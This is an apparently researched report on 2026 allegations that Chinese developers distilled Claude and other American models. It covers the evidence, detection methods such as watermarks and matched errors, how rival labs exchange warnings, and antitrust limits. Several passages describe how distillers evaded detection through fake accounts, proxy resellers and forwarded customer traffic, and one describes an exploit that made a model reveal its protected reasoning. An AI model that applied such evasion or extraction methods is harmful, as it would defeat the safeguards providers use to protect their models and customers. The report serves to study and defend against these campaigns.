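| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by AI agents; use and coordination of tools | Metadata and infrastructure; timing against its public product plans |

DeepSeek is the best known of the three, but it sent less than 1% of the requests, while MiniMax sent about four fifths. DeepSeek's 150,000 requests are also the easiest to explain as something smaller than a company's plan to copy a model, because a few researchers running experiments could send that many without much difficulty. Tracing accounts to individual researchers shows who sent the requests, but not who approved them or what happened to the answers.

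Some of the traffic does suggest an interest in building a product. It included requests to Claude for acceptable ways to answer questions about dissidents, party leaders and authoritarianism. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek probably wanted to train its own models to steer conversations away from censored subjects. A Chinese developer needs such answers for its home market, while a researcher who only wanted to study Claude's reasoning would not. Many Chinese companies have the same need, though, so the requests are stronger evidence that someone was building a product than that DeepSeek was responsible.

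Moonshot used hundreds of accounts and several routes to Claude, which made its activity harder to recognize as one campaign. It first collected answers across many subjects, then focused on trying to extract and reconstruct Claude's reasoning. Anthropic matched the campaign to the profiles of senior Moonshot staff. This is stronger evidence against the company than a match with junior researchers would be, because senior staff are more likely to be acting for it. Anthropic did not publish the profiles or say how close the match was.

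The MiniMax case has the most persuasive sequence of events. Anthropic noticed the campaign while it was still running and before MiniMax released the model it was training. Anthropic could therefore watch the data collection and then the launch, instead of searching old records for a pattern that fitted a model already released. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours.

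That switch fits a developer who wants to copy the best available model, but ordinary customers also rush to new models, which weakens it as evidence. The 13 million exchanges, the narrow focus and the match with MiniMax's plans are together stronger evidence. However, Anthropic did not name the MiniMax model or give the dates, so outsiders cannot check the sequence of events.

### OpenAI's memo and Google's unnamed senders

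In a memo to Congress, OpenAI said it had found that accounts associated with DeepSeek employees reached its models through third-party routers that hid where the requests came from, the Taipei Times reported. OpenAI said the employees had also written code to collect answers automatically. It also described networks of unauthorised resellers, and traced most distillation on its platform to China and some to Russia. The article gives no count of accounts or requests.

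Collecting answers automatically is the normal use of an API, so the code alone does not prove copying. Hiding the source of the requests is stronger evidence, but OpenAI, like Anthropic, does not serve customers in China, so anyone there who wants to use its models for any purpose has to disguise their location. The memo's case therefore depends on what the accounts asked for. The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026) quotes OpenAI describing use by Chinese model providers and university laboratories as "highly beneficial" for creating competing models through distillation, which does not establish that anyone trained on the answers.

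Just Security, an online forum on law and security, treats the memo as corroborating Anthropic's account of DeepSeek. The memo does so to the extent that OpenAI worked from its own records. Two companies that independently identify the same developer make a much stronger case than one, but Anthropic had been receiving help from unnamed industry partners, and the public cannot tell how much each company's suspicions influenced the other's.

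OpenAI made a second accusation on September 30, this time against Moonshot. *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) describes the alleged copying as wide-scale distillation. Anthropic had already accused Moonshot twice.

Google's report is good evidence that the company can detect a copying campaign, but it provides no evidence about who ran this one. Google named no Chinese developer and did not attribute the 100,000 prompts to any company or country. Later accounts have misstated this report more than the others. In written testimony for a House committee hearing in April, Mahmood (2026) counted Google among the American companies that had accused Chinese ones of distillation attacks. Uren (2026), in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, wrote much the same of Google's February findings.

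### Seven developers by September

Anthropic next accused Alibaba, the Chinese technology and online retail group that makes the Qwen models. *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, in a June letter to American senators, Anthropic attributed nearly 29 million exchanges and 25,000 fake accounts to Alibaba's Qwen laboratory. According to Uren, the campaign ran from April 22 to June 5.

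In its September report, Anthropic attributed further campaigns, again with high confidence, to seven developers, including all three from February. The four new ones were Alibaba, Xiaomi, SenseTime and Zhipu, which trades abroad as Z.ai.

| Developer | Exchanges | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI | Over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
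| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |
| SenseTime | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| MiniMax | Not given | Not given | Not given |

The averages assume that "May to July" means three full months. Anthropic attributed 12.1 million exchanges to DeepSeek in two weeks of July, about 80 times as many as in the whole February case. At 2,000 tokens each, those exchanges would contain about 24 billion tokens, more than the complete fine-tuning set of the open model Olmo 3. Lambert's view that DeepSeek's copying was too small to matter was based on the February figure and does not apply to the July one.

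Not all of this traffic was training data. Anthropic reported that DeepSeek and Moonshot had secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude and passed off Claude's answers as their own models' work. Both also kept exchanges for training, but Anthropic could say only that Moonshot saved "at least a portion" of them. The totals therefore measure how much the two developers used Claude, and set an upper limit on what they could have learned from it.

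Forwarding also removes some of the signs that Anthropic had described in February. Real customers ask about many subjects in their own words, so their requests lack the repeated structure and narrow focus of a distiller's prompts. According to Anthropic, Xiaomi instead saved conversations between customers and its own MiMo models, then replayed them to Claude to produce training data. Anthropic suspects that Xiaomi extended a free trial of one model to gather more conversations, because most of the replaying began as the trial was ending. The timing fits, but Xiaomi may have extended the trial simply because it was popular.

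Alibaba's campaign looked more like the February ones. Each request included a fixed instruction that made Claude write out its reasoning before answering. The requests focused on programming and long tasks for AI agents. At its peak, the campaign generated nearly 3 million exchanges a day through more than 3,500 accounts, an average of at most about 860 per account. Anthropic believes the answers helped train three versions of Qwen.

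Zhipu used Claude mostly to edit and grade model outputs. It had Claude clean up reasoning previously captured from Claude, for use in training its own GLM models. In a separate effort before the release of GLM-5.3, Zhipu collected solutions to computer-security challenges from another American company's leading model and had Claude grade them. Anthropic could therefore see, in its own traffic, a campaign that mainly targeted a competitor.

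The remaining two cases involved resellers. SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. A company looking for accounts that were copying its model would have found none, because the questions came from ordinary users who did not know that anyone would sell their conversations. Anthropic alleged that MiniMax set up its own proxy service through a shell company with no visible link to MiniMax. Because the service sold access only to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, and not to MiniMax's own, Anthropic concluded that its purpose was to harvest conversations. But reselling American models in China is also profitable in itself, and a Chinese developer would have good reason to hide that it was doing so.

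Anthropic's two sets of figures for Alibaba are hard to compare. If the June letter counted everything up to June 5, at least 122 million of the 151 million exchanges came in the following eight weeks, an average of about 2.2 million a day. That is possible, given the peak of nearly 3 million a day, but Anthropic may also have identified more accounts later and attributed older traffic to Alibaba. The September report does not explain the difference, and it gives a size for only one of Alibaba's two main pools of accounts.

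### What outsiders can check, and what the accused have answered

In February, Anthropic published a summary of its evidence, saying it wanted to make the evidence available to everyone with a stake in the matter. Outsiders cannot use the summary to trace accounts. Anthropic showed in its September report that it can share more, listing web domains and a network address for a network of fraudulent dating apps so that other companies could look for them in their own records, but it listed nothing comparable for the seven developers.

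Publishing the records would reveal customers' private conversations, and a published indicator soon loses its value because the people it exposes stop using it. Anthropic also shares indicators privately, so its partners and the authorities can test its claims, but everyone else has to judge how reliable Anthropic is.

Outsiders could have tested the forwarding claim while the alleged forwarding was going on. A customer of DeepSeek or Moonshot could have sent the same questions to the developer's own service, to a copy of its open-weight model and to Claude. If the service's answers had matched Claude's and differed from the open-weight model's, that would have supported Anthropic's account without access to its records. The customer would also have had to rule out a reseller between them and the developer, which could have made the same substitution. The test is much less useful now, because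 a developer can stop forwarding requests at any time.

In July, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, announced that the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Fable, Anthropic's most capable generally available model, to develop its own Kimi K3 (SiliconANGLE, *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI*, 2026). Anthropic's September report does not support the claim about Fable. According to the report, the requests that Moonshot forwarded went overwhelmingly to Opus, a different class of Claude models. The only distillation case it mentions involving Fable or the more advanced Mythos class is an attempt on Fable by Zhipu, which gave up. Kratsios may have had other information, but he published none. Researchers interviewed by Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*, pointed to this lack of evidence,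 and some credited the model's own technical innovations.

The accused developers have given outsiders little information for judging the allegations. The day after the February post, The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Alleges 'Industrial-Scale Distillation Attacks' On Claude By Chinese AI Companies* (2026) reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not issued an official statement. Alibaba did not answer the state-run Global Times in June. Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reported that Alibaba also did not immediately respond to questions about the September report.

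Others have spoken in their place. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), in the Global Times, quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at SenseTime, who called distillation a common technique and accused Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder" behind it. Three months later, Anthropic named SenseTime. After American security agencies issued their own advisory in September, China's commerce ministry also rejected the accusations as groundless, Xinhua reported in *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026).

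Neither reply addresses the accounts, the metadata or the forwarded requests. Silence on these points is poor evidence either way. A company might stay silent because the accusation is true, or because a detailed denial would expose its training methods or create legal risks. A developer that could rebut the accusation could let an independent auditor examine where its training data came from, though no developer would be eager to show a rival's investigators how it builds its models.

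### Testing the released model

An investigator can examine the student model to show that its developer trained it on the collected answers. This is easiest when the model's weights are public.

The simplest test is to ask the model what it is. *Being Second Best In the AGI Race Just Got Way Cheaper* (ignacyr, 2026), a blog post about Kimi K3, reported that the model identified itself as Claude 15% of the time. A model trained on Claude's answers may well pick up the name, but it may also have learned it from the many conversations with Claude that people post on the web. The post also appeared before Moonshot released K3's weights, so the test must have used a hosted service. If Moonshot was forwarding some requests to Claude, as Anthropic later reported, some of the answers may have come from Claude itself. Repeating the test on the downloaded weights would rule that out.

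Uneven abilities are even weaker evidence of copying. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026) observed that K3 came close to leading American models on popular tests but was far behind in cybersecurity and mathematics, and suggested that this might point to distillation. However, every model tends to learn what its training data covers, whether or not it was distilled, so a developer that concentrated on popular tests would get the same result without copying anyone.

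A watermark could provide firmer evidence. The teacher's owner uses a secret key to divide the vocabulary into two halves, "green" and "red", with a different division after each sequence of words. The teacher then slightly favours green words whenever several would do equally well. Readers notice nothing, but a student trained on enough of this text can acquire a faint preference for the same words. Someone who has the key can look for it by counting the green words $g$ among $n$ words that the student writes:

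$$z=\frac{g-n/2}{\sqrt{n}/2}$$

Without any watermark, about half the words should be green, and $z$ should be close to zero. Suppose the student writes 10,000 words and 5,200 are green. Then $z$ is 4, and a score at least that high would occur by chance about once in 30,000 tests if the words were independent. If only 51% of the words were green, the investigator would need 40,000 words to reach the same score. With an open-weight model, the investigator can generate as many words as the test requires.

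This would prove that watermarked text had entered the student's training data, but not how it got there. The developer could have collected it from the teacher, bought it from a reseller or picked it up from public web pages. The owner could narrow the possibilities by using a separate key for accounts it already suspects. If the student's output then showed a bias toward that key, text from those accounts must have reached its training data, which would link the traffic to the model. Neither Anthropic nor Google reported such a result in its disclosures.

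Investigators can look for signs of copying without a secret key by comparing two models' errors. Suppose that two models take a test with four options per question and both get the same 200 questions wrong. If each picked among the three wrong options at random, they would choose the same one about 67 times. Unrelated models can match more often than that, because some wrong options are more plausible than others and developers train their models on much of the same public text. If pairs with no known connection typically match on 110 questions, a pair that matches on 130 has a suspicious excess of 20, not 63. Investigators therefore need a good set of unrelated models for comparison, and these are becoming hard to find as AI-written text spreads across the web.

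An arbitrary error is stronger evidence of copying than one that models could easily make on their own. Mapmakers used to add streets that did not exist, because a rival whose map showed the same street had almost certainly copied it. Similarly, a model's owner could return an unusual but harmless detail to suspect accounts and later look for it in a student model. As with a watermark, the test would show little if the detail had reached the public web.

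All of these tests look for the teacher's words or habits, so they can miss a student that learned only from grades and may never have been trained on the teacher's writing. A developer that used Claude only to grade its own model's attempts could improve that model a good deal without leaving a watermark or a borrowed phrase in the result, and the only evidence would be in Anthropic's traffic records.

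## How rival companies exchange warnings through the Frontier Model Forum

Most of the evidence about a copying campaign stays in the private records of the company that found it, so rivals can use it only if that company shares it. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum have had an agreement for doing so since March 2025. The *FMF Information Sharing* page lists an announcement, a progress update and an issue brief about the agreement, none of which mentions distillation.

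### What the agreement covers

The Forum spent a year settling the agreement's scope and legal protections with its members' experts and lawyers, according to its announcement, *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. It had already tried sharing information on a small scale, alerting researchers at the other companies when Anthropic published several jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) and when OpenAI published reports on misuse of its models. The agreement is voluntary, and the announcement describes the sharing as "narrowly scoped" to risks to national security and public safety.

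Members can share three categories of information. Vulnerabilities are flaws that undermine a model's safety, security or intended function, such as a jailbreak. Threats are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it. For threats, members can name suspected actors, describe their methods and pass on indicators. Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks.

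The Frontier Model Forum's issue brief *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, published on May 12, 2026, added the rules for recipients. A company that receives information may use it for nine purposes.

| Permitted use | What the recipient may do |
|---|---|
| Threat detection and security | Improve its detection; compile indicators and profiles of threat actors |
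| Monitoring and detection systems | Spot odd behaviour, unauthorised access and possible misuse |
| Safeguards | Strengthen defences against known methods of attack |
| Vulnerability assessments | Find and fix weaknesses in its own systems |
| Incident response | Prepare countermeasures for safety and security incidents |
| Model evaluations | Design tests for safety and security risks |
| Safe development of models | Adjust training to close known safety gaps |
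| Safety research | Study safety and support independent evaluations |
| Safety guidance | Write internal policies and compliance procedures |

The first four purposes matter most to a company looking for copiers. The list includes no commercial purpose, so a company would not be allowed to use a warning to plan its own products or prices, even if the warning revealed which abilities a Chinese developer wanted. But the brief describes no audits or penalties, and a rival would struggle to tell whether a company had used a warning in a product decision.

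The Forum separates the sharing of warnings between companies from incident reporting, in which a company notifies a government about a specific event, usually because the law requires it. It wants companies to use voluntary channels for near misses and early signs, such as a suspicion that some accounts are collecting training data.

### Where distillation fits

Under the agreement, a copying campaign is best classed as a threat. Distillers who open accounts under false names, from a country the company does not serve, gain unauthorised access. Some also exploit a vulnerability, such as a flaw that exposes the model's hidden reasoning. A customer with a genuine account in a permitted country is harder to classify, because the company has authorised the access and the breach comes later, when the customer trains a competing model on the answers.

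The limit to national security and public safety is a bigger problem. In his June testimony, Meserole applied the Forum's argument about missing safeguards to cyberattacks, saying that state-linked groups or criminals could use a student model to hack water systems, hospitals and local governments. He told the subcommittee that efforts to secure critical infrastructure would fail without a parallel effort to address adversarial distillation.

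This argument is much stronger for some answers than for others. In September, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI published an advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns...* (2026). It alleges that DeepSeek distilled creative writing as well as skills for AI agents, and that Alibaba distilled customer service dialogue. A Chinese model that handles complaints better may take customers from American companies, but it poses little danger to the public.

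A member could probably justify a warning about most large campaigns, because most of them also collect answers about coding. Such a warning would protect the member's revenue as well as public safety, and the published rules do not forbid that. But it is unclear whether a member could justify a warning about a campaign that collected only customer service dialogue. The members have not published a rule for such cases, and Meserole asked for legal guidance on distillation in particular.

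Some warnings travel outside the Forum. In February 2026, Anthropic was already sharing indicators with other labs, cloud providers and authorities. The Forum's channel could have reached its member labs and the cloud providers Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but not the authorities, because in May the Forum was still exploring how to share with governments. So Anthropic must have sent at least some indicators by another route, probably directly.

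### One warning, from company A to company B

The clearest public example of a warning concerns a campaign against OpenAI in July 2026. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, reports that OpenAI first noticed a little suspicious activity on July 1. On July 24 and 25 it saw 16,000 matching prompts from 4,000 users, an average of four each, far too few for any one user to stand out. The number of suspicious users had reached 15,000 by July 28, when OpenAI shut the campaign down.

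OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" of the activity to people working for Moonshot but gave no technical evidence. Its post *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* calls the activity "consistent with adversarial distillation", which means OpenAI inferred the purpose. The operators had found a way to make the model reproduce its protected reasoning. OpenAI told CyberScoop that other companies' models had the same vulnerability, and that it had shared information about the incident with groups including the Forum.

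The public does not know what OpenAI sent or when. Some kinds of information lose their value quickly. The number of suspicious users nearly quadrupled in three days, so a list of accounts sent a week later would have done little to stop the same people elsewhere. A description of the vulnerability, however, would have stayed useful until every other company had fixed it.

Only the first and last steps of a more ordinary warning about accounts are publicly documented. Anthropic has described how it detects a campaign, and has said that industry partners confirmed some of its attributions from activity on their own platforms. The description here of the steps in between is based on common practice in cybersecurity, and the Forum's members may do some of them differently.

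Company A begins by choosing indicators that company B can look for in its own records.

| Indicator | What company B can find | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Network address | Accounts that connect from the same place | A reseller's other customers share the address |
| Account details, such as an email domain or payment card | Accounts that the same people opened | Distillers can buy new ones |
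| Behaviour, such as coordinated timing | Groups of accounts that act together | Large automated jobs can look similar |
| Hashed prompt | The same instruction in B's own traffic | A small change of wording breaks the match |

A hash is a short string of characters that a formula computes from a text. The same text always produces the same hash, but nobody can recover a long text from its hash. Company A can therefore send the hash of a suspicious prompt without revealing the prompt, and company B can compute hashes of the prompts it receives and look for a match. This would work well for the fixed instruction that Anthropic found in Alibaba's requests, but not for a prompt that the distiller rewrites slightly each time, because changing a single letter produces a completely different hash.

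Companies can get around this by hashing short pieces of the prompt. A prompt of 44 words contains 40 overlapping runs of five words. If the distiller changes one word in the middle, five of those runs change and the other 35 still match. But B could guess a run of five common words more easily than a whole prompt, so this method reveals more about what the customer wrote.

Hashing also protects some indicators much better than others. The older and still very common kind of network address, IPv4, has only about 4.3 billion possible values, so a computer can hash all of them in under an hour. Anyone who receives a plain hash of such an address can therefore recover the address.

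Company A has reasons to withhold almost everything else. The conversations may contain private information about customers, and details of A's detection systems would help distillers if they leaked. A full record of a copying campaign also includes the model's answers, which are the training set the distiller wanted. If Anthropic gave OpenAI the 13 million exchanges it attributed to MiniMax, OpenAI would have everything MiniMax had collected. The Forum's rules would allow OpenAI to train on shared material only to close safety gaps, but Anthropic could not easily check whether OpenAI had complied.

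Security teams usually label a warning to show who may see it. In a common scheme, red means only the recipients, amber means their organisation and sometimes its clients, green means the wider security community, and clear means anyone. The agencies' September advisory is labelled clear, but a list of live indicators would normally have a stricter label.

Company B then searches its records for matches. Under the permitted uses, its security staff may use the warning to find and profile a threat, but its sales staff may not use it to study A's customers. A match gives B a reason to investigate an account, and B decides for itself what to do next. B can then tell A what it found, which can help A confirm that several groups of accounts belong to one developer or learn that an indicator mostly matches innocent customers.

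### How much a second company's evidence adds

In the earlier example of the rare copier, Company A's detector flagged 950 copiers and 9,990 innocent accounts, so just under 9% of its flags were correct.

Now suppose that company B sends indicators from a campaign on its own service. They match 60% of the copying accounts at A but only 3% of the innocent ones, which makes a match 20 times likelier for a copier. Among the accounts that A had already flagged, 570 copiers and about 300 innocent accounts match. The share of these accounts that are really copying is

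$$\frac{570}{570+300}\approx 0.66$$

or about 66%. The same result follows from multiplying the odds. Before the warning, the odds that a flagged account was copying were 950 to 9,990. A match multiplies them by 20:

$$\frac{950}{9{,}990}\times 20\approx 1.9$$

Odds of 1.9 to 1 are again a probability of about 66%. Only the ratio of 20 affects this result, so indicators that matched 30% of copiers and 1.5% of innocent accounts would make a flag just as reliable, but they would find only half as many copiers. Even with a match rate of 60%, 380 of the 950 flagged copiers do not match, and A would miss them if it acted only on matches.

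These figures are invented, like those in the original example, and no company has published how often a rival's indicators match its own accounts. The calculation also assumes that A and B make their mistakes independently, which is more plausible for two companies than for two detectors at the same company. For example, the business that sorts a million complaints with Claude will not appear in OpenAI's records unless it also uses OpenAI's models.

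### How a proxy service misleads both companies

Proxy services undermine this independence because they mix distillers' requests with those of ordinary customers. If a service resells both Claude and ChatGPT, its ordinary customers can look suspicious to both Anthropic and OpenAI for the same reason.

Suppose that 3,000 of the 9,990 innocent accounts that A flagged belong to a proxy service, and that the service also carries the distiller's traffic. Here "innocent" means only that nobody is using the account to copy the model. Company B has seen the distiller arrive through this service and sends A the service's network addresses. These match the ordinary customers' accounts as often as the copiers', at 60%, which adds 1,800 false matches. The other 6,990 innocent accounts still match 3% of the time and add about 210. The share of matches that are right falls to

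$$\frac{570}{570+1{,}800+210}\approx 0.22$$

Among flagged accounts, a copier's account is now only about three times as likely to match as an innocent one. Company B's evidence is accurate, since the distiller did use those addresses, but it doesn't distinguish the distiller from the service's other customers.

This mistake may not matter much to a company that only wants to close accounts. Anthropic doesn't allow resellers to serve customers in China, so it could close the 1,800 accounts even if nobody was using them for copying. The mistake is more serious when a company estimates the size of a campaign or accuses a developer. If A counted all 2,580 matching accounts as one developer's work, it would overstate the number of copying accounts more than fourfold.

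Behavioural indicators help here because a proxy service's customers share its addresses but not each other's prompts. An account that matches on both the address and a hashed distillation prompt is much more likely to be copying. But the same account may also carry an ordinary programmer's requests, so the company has to judge the requests individually rather than the account as a whole.

Companies can also mistake a repeated suspicion for independent confirmation. Suppose Anthropic tells Google that an address belongs to DeepSeek, Google labels its own traffic accordingly, and both companies then warn OpenAI. OpenAI appears to have two independent warnings, but both rest on Anthropic's claim. Members can avoid this by recording who first made each observation and what evidence supports it.

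### Who is outside the channel

xAI is the most obvious absentee. The NSA, CISA and FBI list its Grok 4 among the models that DeepSeek distilled, and another Grok model among those that Moonshot used. Mahmood told the House committee in April that xAI had accused Chinese companies of distillation attacks. xAI did, however, sign a White House safety pact on September 30 alongside Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

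xAI's absence from the Forum limits what both it and the members can learn. According to the agencies, Chinese companies spread their requests across several providers so that no single one sees the whole campaign. If a distiller loses its Claude accounts and moves to Grok, a warning shared only among Forum members will not reach xAI, and the members cannot use xAI's records to confirm their suspicions. Members can still warn xAI directly if their agreement allows it.

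In February the Forum announced a pilot to share warnings with companies outside its membership, beginning with other developers of frontier models, and in May it was still working on this. Smaller developers would have to wait, although they have fewer security staff and might gain more from each warning. But each new recipient could also leak the list of indicators, which would show distillers which accounts and addresses to replace.

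Amazon, Google and Microsoft are Forum members that run cloud platforms, but those platforms are only partly included in the Forum's warning system. When a customer uses Claude through another company's cloud, the cloud provider may have the customer's payment details and network address, while Anthropic sees little of either. The two companies may have to combine their records to find a copying campaign on that platform. It is not public whether the Forum's warnings reach the staff who investigate cloud customers at the three members.

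Aggregators, which sell many companies' models through one service, present a similar problem. The agencies warn that some automatically hide information about their users, and they recommend comparing activity across model developers, clouds and aggregators. A legitimate aggregator could help because it knows who its customers are, but a Chinese transfer station has little reason to, since its customers pay it partly to hide where they are.

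Warnings about accounts also help little when a developer buys other people's conversations with a model, as Anthropic says SenseTime did. In *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, Martindale (2026) judged this harder to stop than direct attacks. Companies could instead share the names of the data vendors, then look for the vendors' sources among their own customers.

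Mistakes in the arrangement can harm customers, who have no visible part in it. In the example, even good evidence from B left about 300 innocent accounts among the matches. If several companies acted on the same warning, an innocent customer could lose access to most leading American models at once, without knowing that the decisions had a common source. The Forum's published documents mention protections for confidentiality and intellectual property, and compliance with antitrust law, but no way for a customer to challenge a mistaken warning. European law can treat a network address as personal data, which limits what a company may share about customers in Europe.

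### What older sharing centres found, and what the Forum has reported

Other industries have exchanged warnings for much longer. In the late 1990s American companies began to set up information sharing and analysis centres, each serving one sector, such as banking or water supply. Meserole described the Forum's channel as a complement to these centres. WaterISAC, the water sector's centre, relayed the agencies' advisory on distillation to its members two days after publication, in *Joint Advisory* (2026).

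That case was easy because the advisory was public and water utilities in different towns rarely compete. The Forum's members compete for the same customers. If company A spends weeks investigating a campaign and warns B, A does the work and its rival shares the benefit, so each member has some reason to wait for the others to share first. But every member loses if a distiller can use any one of their models to build a cheap competitor. The Forum acknowledged in its May brief that sharing depends heavily on trust and quickly loses its value if members fear that it will put them at a competitive disadvantage or expose them to legal liability.

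Sending more warnings does not solve this. The brief cautions against flooding members with information that lacks context or priority, and against sharing so loosely that nobody is responsible for acting on a warning. The US government had the first problem with Automated Indicator Sharing, which lets agencies and companies exchange indicators automatically. In 2022, the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general reported that users found most of the indicators had too little context to act on. Two years later, the inspector general reported that the number of indicators shared had fallen 93% between 2020 and 2022, partly because one important federal contributor had stopped sharing. The Forum has only six members, so it could also lose much of its information if one stopped sharing.

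The Forum's results are difficult to judge. Its *Progress Update*, published on February 16, 2026, reported that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. They had also used the channel to prepare guidance and test data for prompts that could serve legitimate or harmful work in biology and computer security. The May brief called the first year's results "promising" and credited the sharing with concrete improvements at member firms. Neither document gives the number of warnings members sent or the number of accounts they found as a result.

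The companies have said more about their own defences. OpenAI acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week for unauthorised distillation and shares indicators with other model providers, according to webindia123's *OpenAI strengthens safeguards against AI model distillation* (2026). In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) gave early evidence that new methods had cut the data distillers collect from Claude by around 90 to 99%. Neither figure shows how much the companies' warnings to each other helped. To measure that, they would have to count the copying accounts they found only because of a warning, and the innocent customers those warnings led them to suspect.

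## What competition law allows the companies to share

The members of the Frontier Model Forum compete with each other, so American antitrust law applies to their agreements, including those about protecting their models. They are fairly free to exchange evidence about a copying campaign, but the law is much stricter about joint responses, such as an agreement to refuse to serve the same customer. In July 2026 members of Congress introduced a bill that would protect more of this cooperation, but Congress does not appear to have passed it by early December.

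### Why agreements between rivals are suspect

The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that restrain trade, because rivals who agree on how to behave remove the pressure to offer customers better products or lower prices. Anthropic can refuse to sell Claude to a company it distrusts, and OpenAI can turn the same company away a day later for its own reasons, but they risk breaking the law if they decide together.

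Courts treat a few kinds of agreement as illegal in themselves ("per se"), including agreements between competitors to fix prices or divide up customers. Once a plaintiff proves such an agreement, the companies cannot defend it by showing that the price was fair or that they meant well. Courts judge most other agreements case by case, under the "rule of reason". They consider how much of the market the companies control, how the agreement harms or helps competition, and whether the companies could have achieved the same benefits with less harm. Courts usually judge exchanges of information under this test, although they may also treat an exchange as evidence of a secret agreement on prices.

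The outcome of the case-by-case test is hard to predict, and a company that guesses wrong can face heavy penalties. A customer or competitor who wins an antitrust suit collects three times its losses plus legal fees, and can recover the whole sum from any one participant. The Justice Department can prosecute price-fixing and similar agreements as crimes, and individuals can go to prison for up to ten years. A company's lawyers have little reason to approve a warning that mainly helps a rival if it carries even a small risk of these penalties.

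Two old Supreme Court decisions concern similar situations. In 1925 the Court ruled on cement manufacturers who had pooled their records on building contractors. A contractor could buy the cement for a particular job at an agreed price, and some signed contracts with several manufacturers for the same job to get more than it needed. The Court allowed the manufacturers to share records because this helped them prevent fraud, and the government had not shown that they had agreed on prices or output. A list of accounts that distillers opened under false names serves a similar purpose.

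In 1941 the US Supreme Court ruled that members of the Fashion Originators' Guild, a group of dress designers, had run an illegal boycott by refusing to sell to shops that stocked cheap copies of their designs. The Guild argued that it was defending its members against piracy, but the Court said the designers could not have combined to police copying themselves even if it had been unlawful in every state. The Guild went further than AI companies would need to, because it punished the shops as well as the copiers. Still, any group of competitors that enforces its own rules against copying could face a similar ruling.

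### What the government has told companies since 2014

Fear of antitrust law discouraged companies from exchanging warnings about hacking long before it affected AI. In April 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce antitrust law, acknowledged that some companies held back because their lawyers advised it. In a joint statement, the agencies denied that antitrust was "a roadblock to legitimate cybersecurity information sharing". They reasoned that technical details of an attack are very different from prices or business plans. *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, an August 2026 Just Security article by Schnabel and Crane, quotes the statement and argues for similar protection for AI companies.

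The statement could not stop private plaintiffs or state governments from suing. Congress went further with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which says that companies do not violate antitrust law when they exchange indicators of a cyberattack, or help each other deal with one, for cybersecurity purposes. Schnabel and Crane think the Act may not have changed much about what was legal, but made companies far more certain about it.

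The 2015 Act fits distillation poorly. It covers threats to the security, availability, confidentiality or integrity of a computer system or the information on it, and it excludes conduct that only breaches consumer terms of service. A distiller who tricks a model into revealing its hidden reasoning arguably attacks the confidentiality of information. But a distiller who pays for an account and asks ordinary questions gets what the company sells, and mainly breaches its terms. The exclusion mentions only consumer terms, so it may not apply to businesses that use an API, but a careful lawyer would still hesitate to rely on the Act for every warning about copying.

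The Act could also expire. Congress wrote it to last ten years and then extended it temporarily. MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, reported that lawmakers had left a renewal out of the previous annual defence bill, and that the Act would expire on January 30, 2026. In July, the sponsors of the AI bill still said that current law protected companies that share information about cyber threats, which implies another extension. A company relying on the Act in December would need to check that Congress had renewed it again.

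For other kinds of cooperation, companies could consult the two agencies' 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors until the agencies withdrew them in December 2024 without a replacement. The guidelines offered a general assurance to collaborations whose members together held no more than 20% of a market, which probably would not have covered OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. But they also explained how the agencies analysed exchanges of information, and lawyers at companies of any size could use that explanation.

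In February 2026 the agencies asked for public comments on new guidelines. RAND, the Competitive Enterprise Institute and several other research groups urged them to address cooperation on AI security. In April the White House promised to make coordination against distillation easier, but according to Schnabel and Crane, the agencies had still not issued guidance on such cooperation by August. In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) collected the views of antitrust experts, many of whom were still recommending this guidance.

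### What the Forum's members had discussed by June

Schnabel and Crane quote testimony that Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, gave to Congress in June. He said that members had taken a "fairly conservative approach" even to discussing how to identify distillation. Because of antitrust concerns, they "have not had a conversation about how to counter it". His account was much more modest than Bloomberg's headline in April, which described OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as uniting to combat copying.

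The two accounts are compatible if the companies exchanged evidence and each decided alone what to do about it. But the testimony rules out many closer forms of cooperation, such as a common policy through the Forum on blocking distillers or checking customers' identities.

Schnabel and Crane overstate their case when they write that American companies are not collaborating to stop the copying. Industry partners had helped Anthropic confirm some of its attributions, and OpenAI had shared information about the July campaign with the Forum. Telling rivals about a flaw so they can fix it helps counter distillation, even if each company makes its own repairs.

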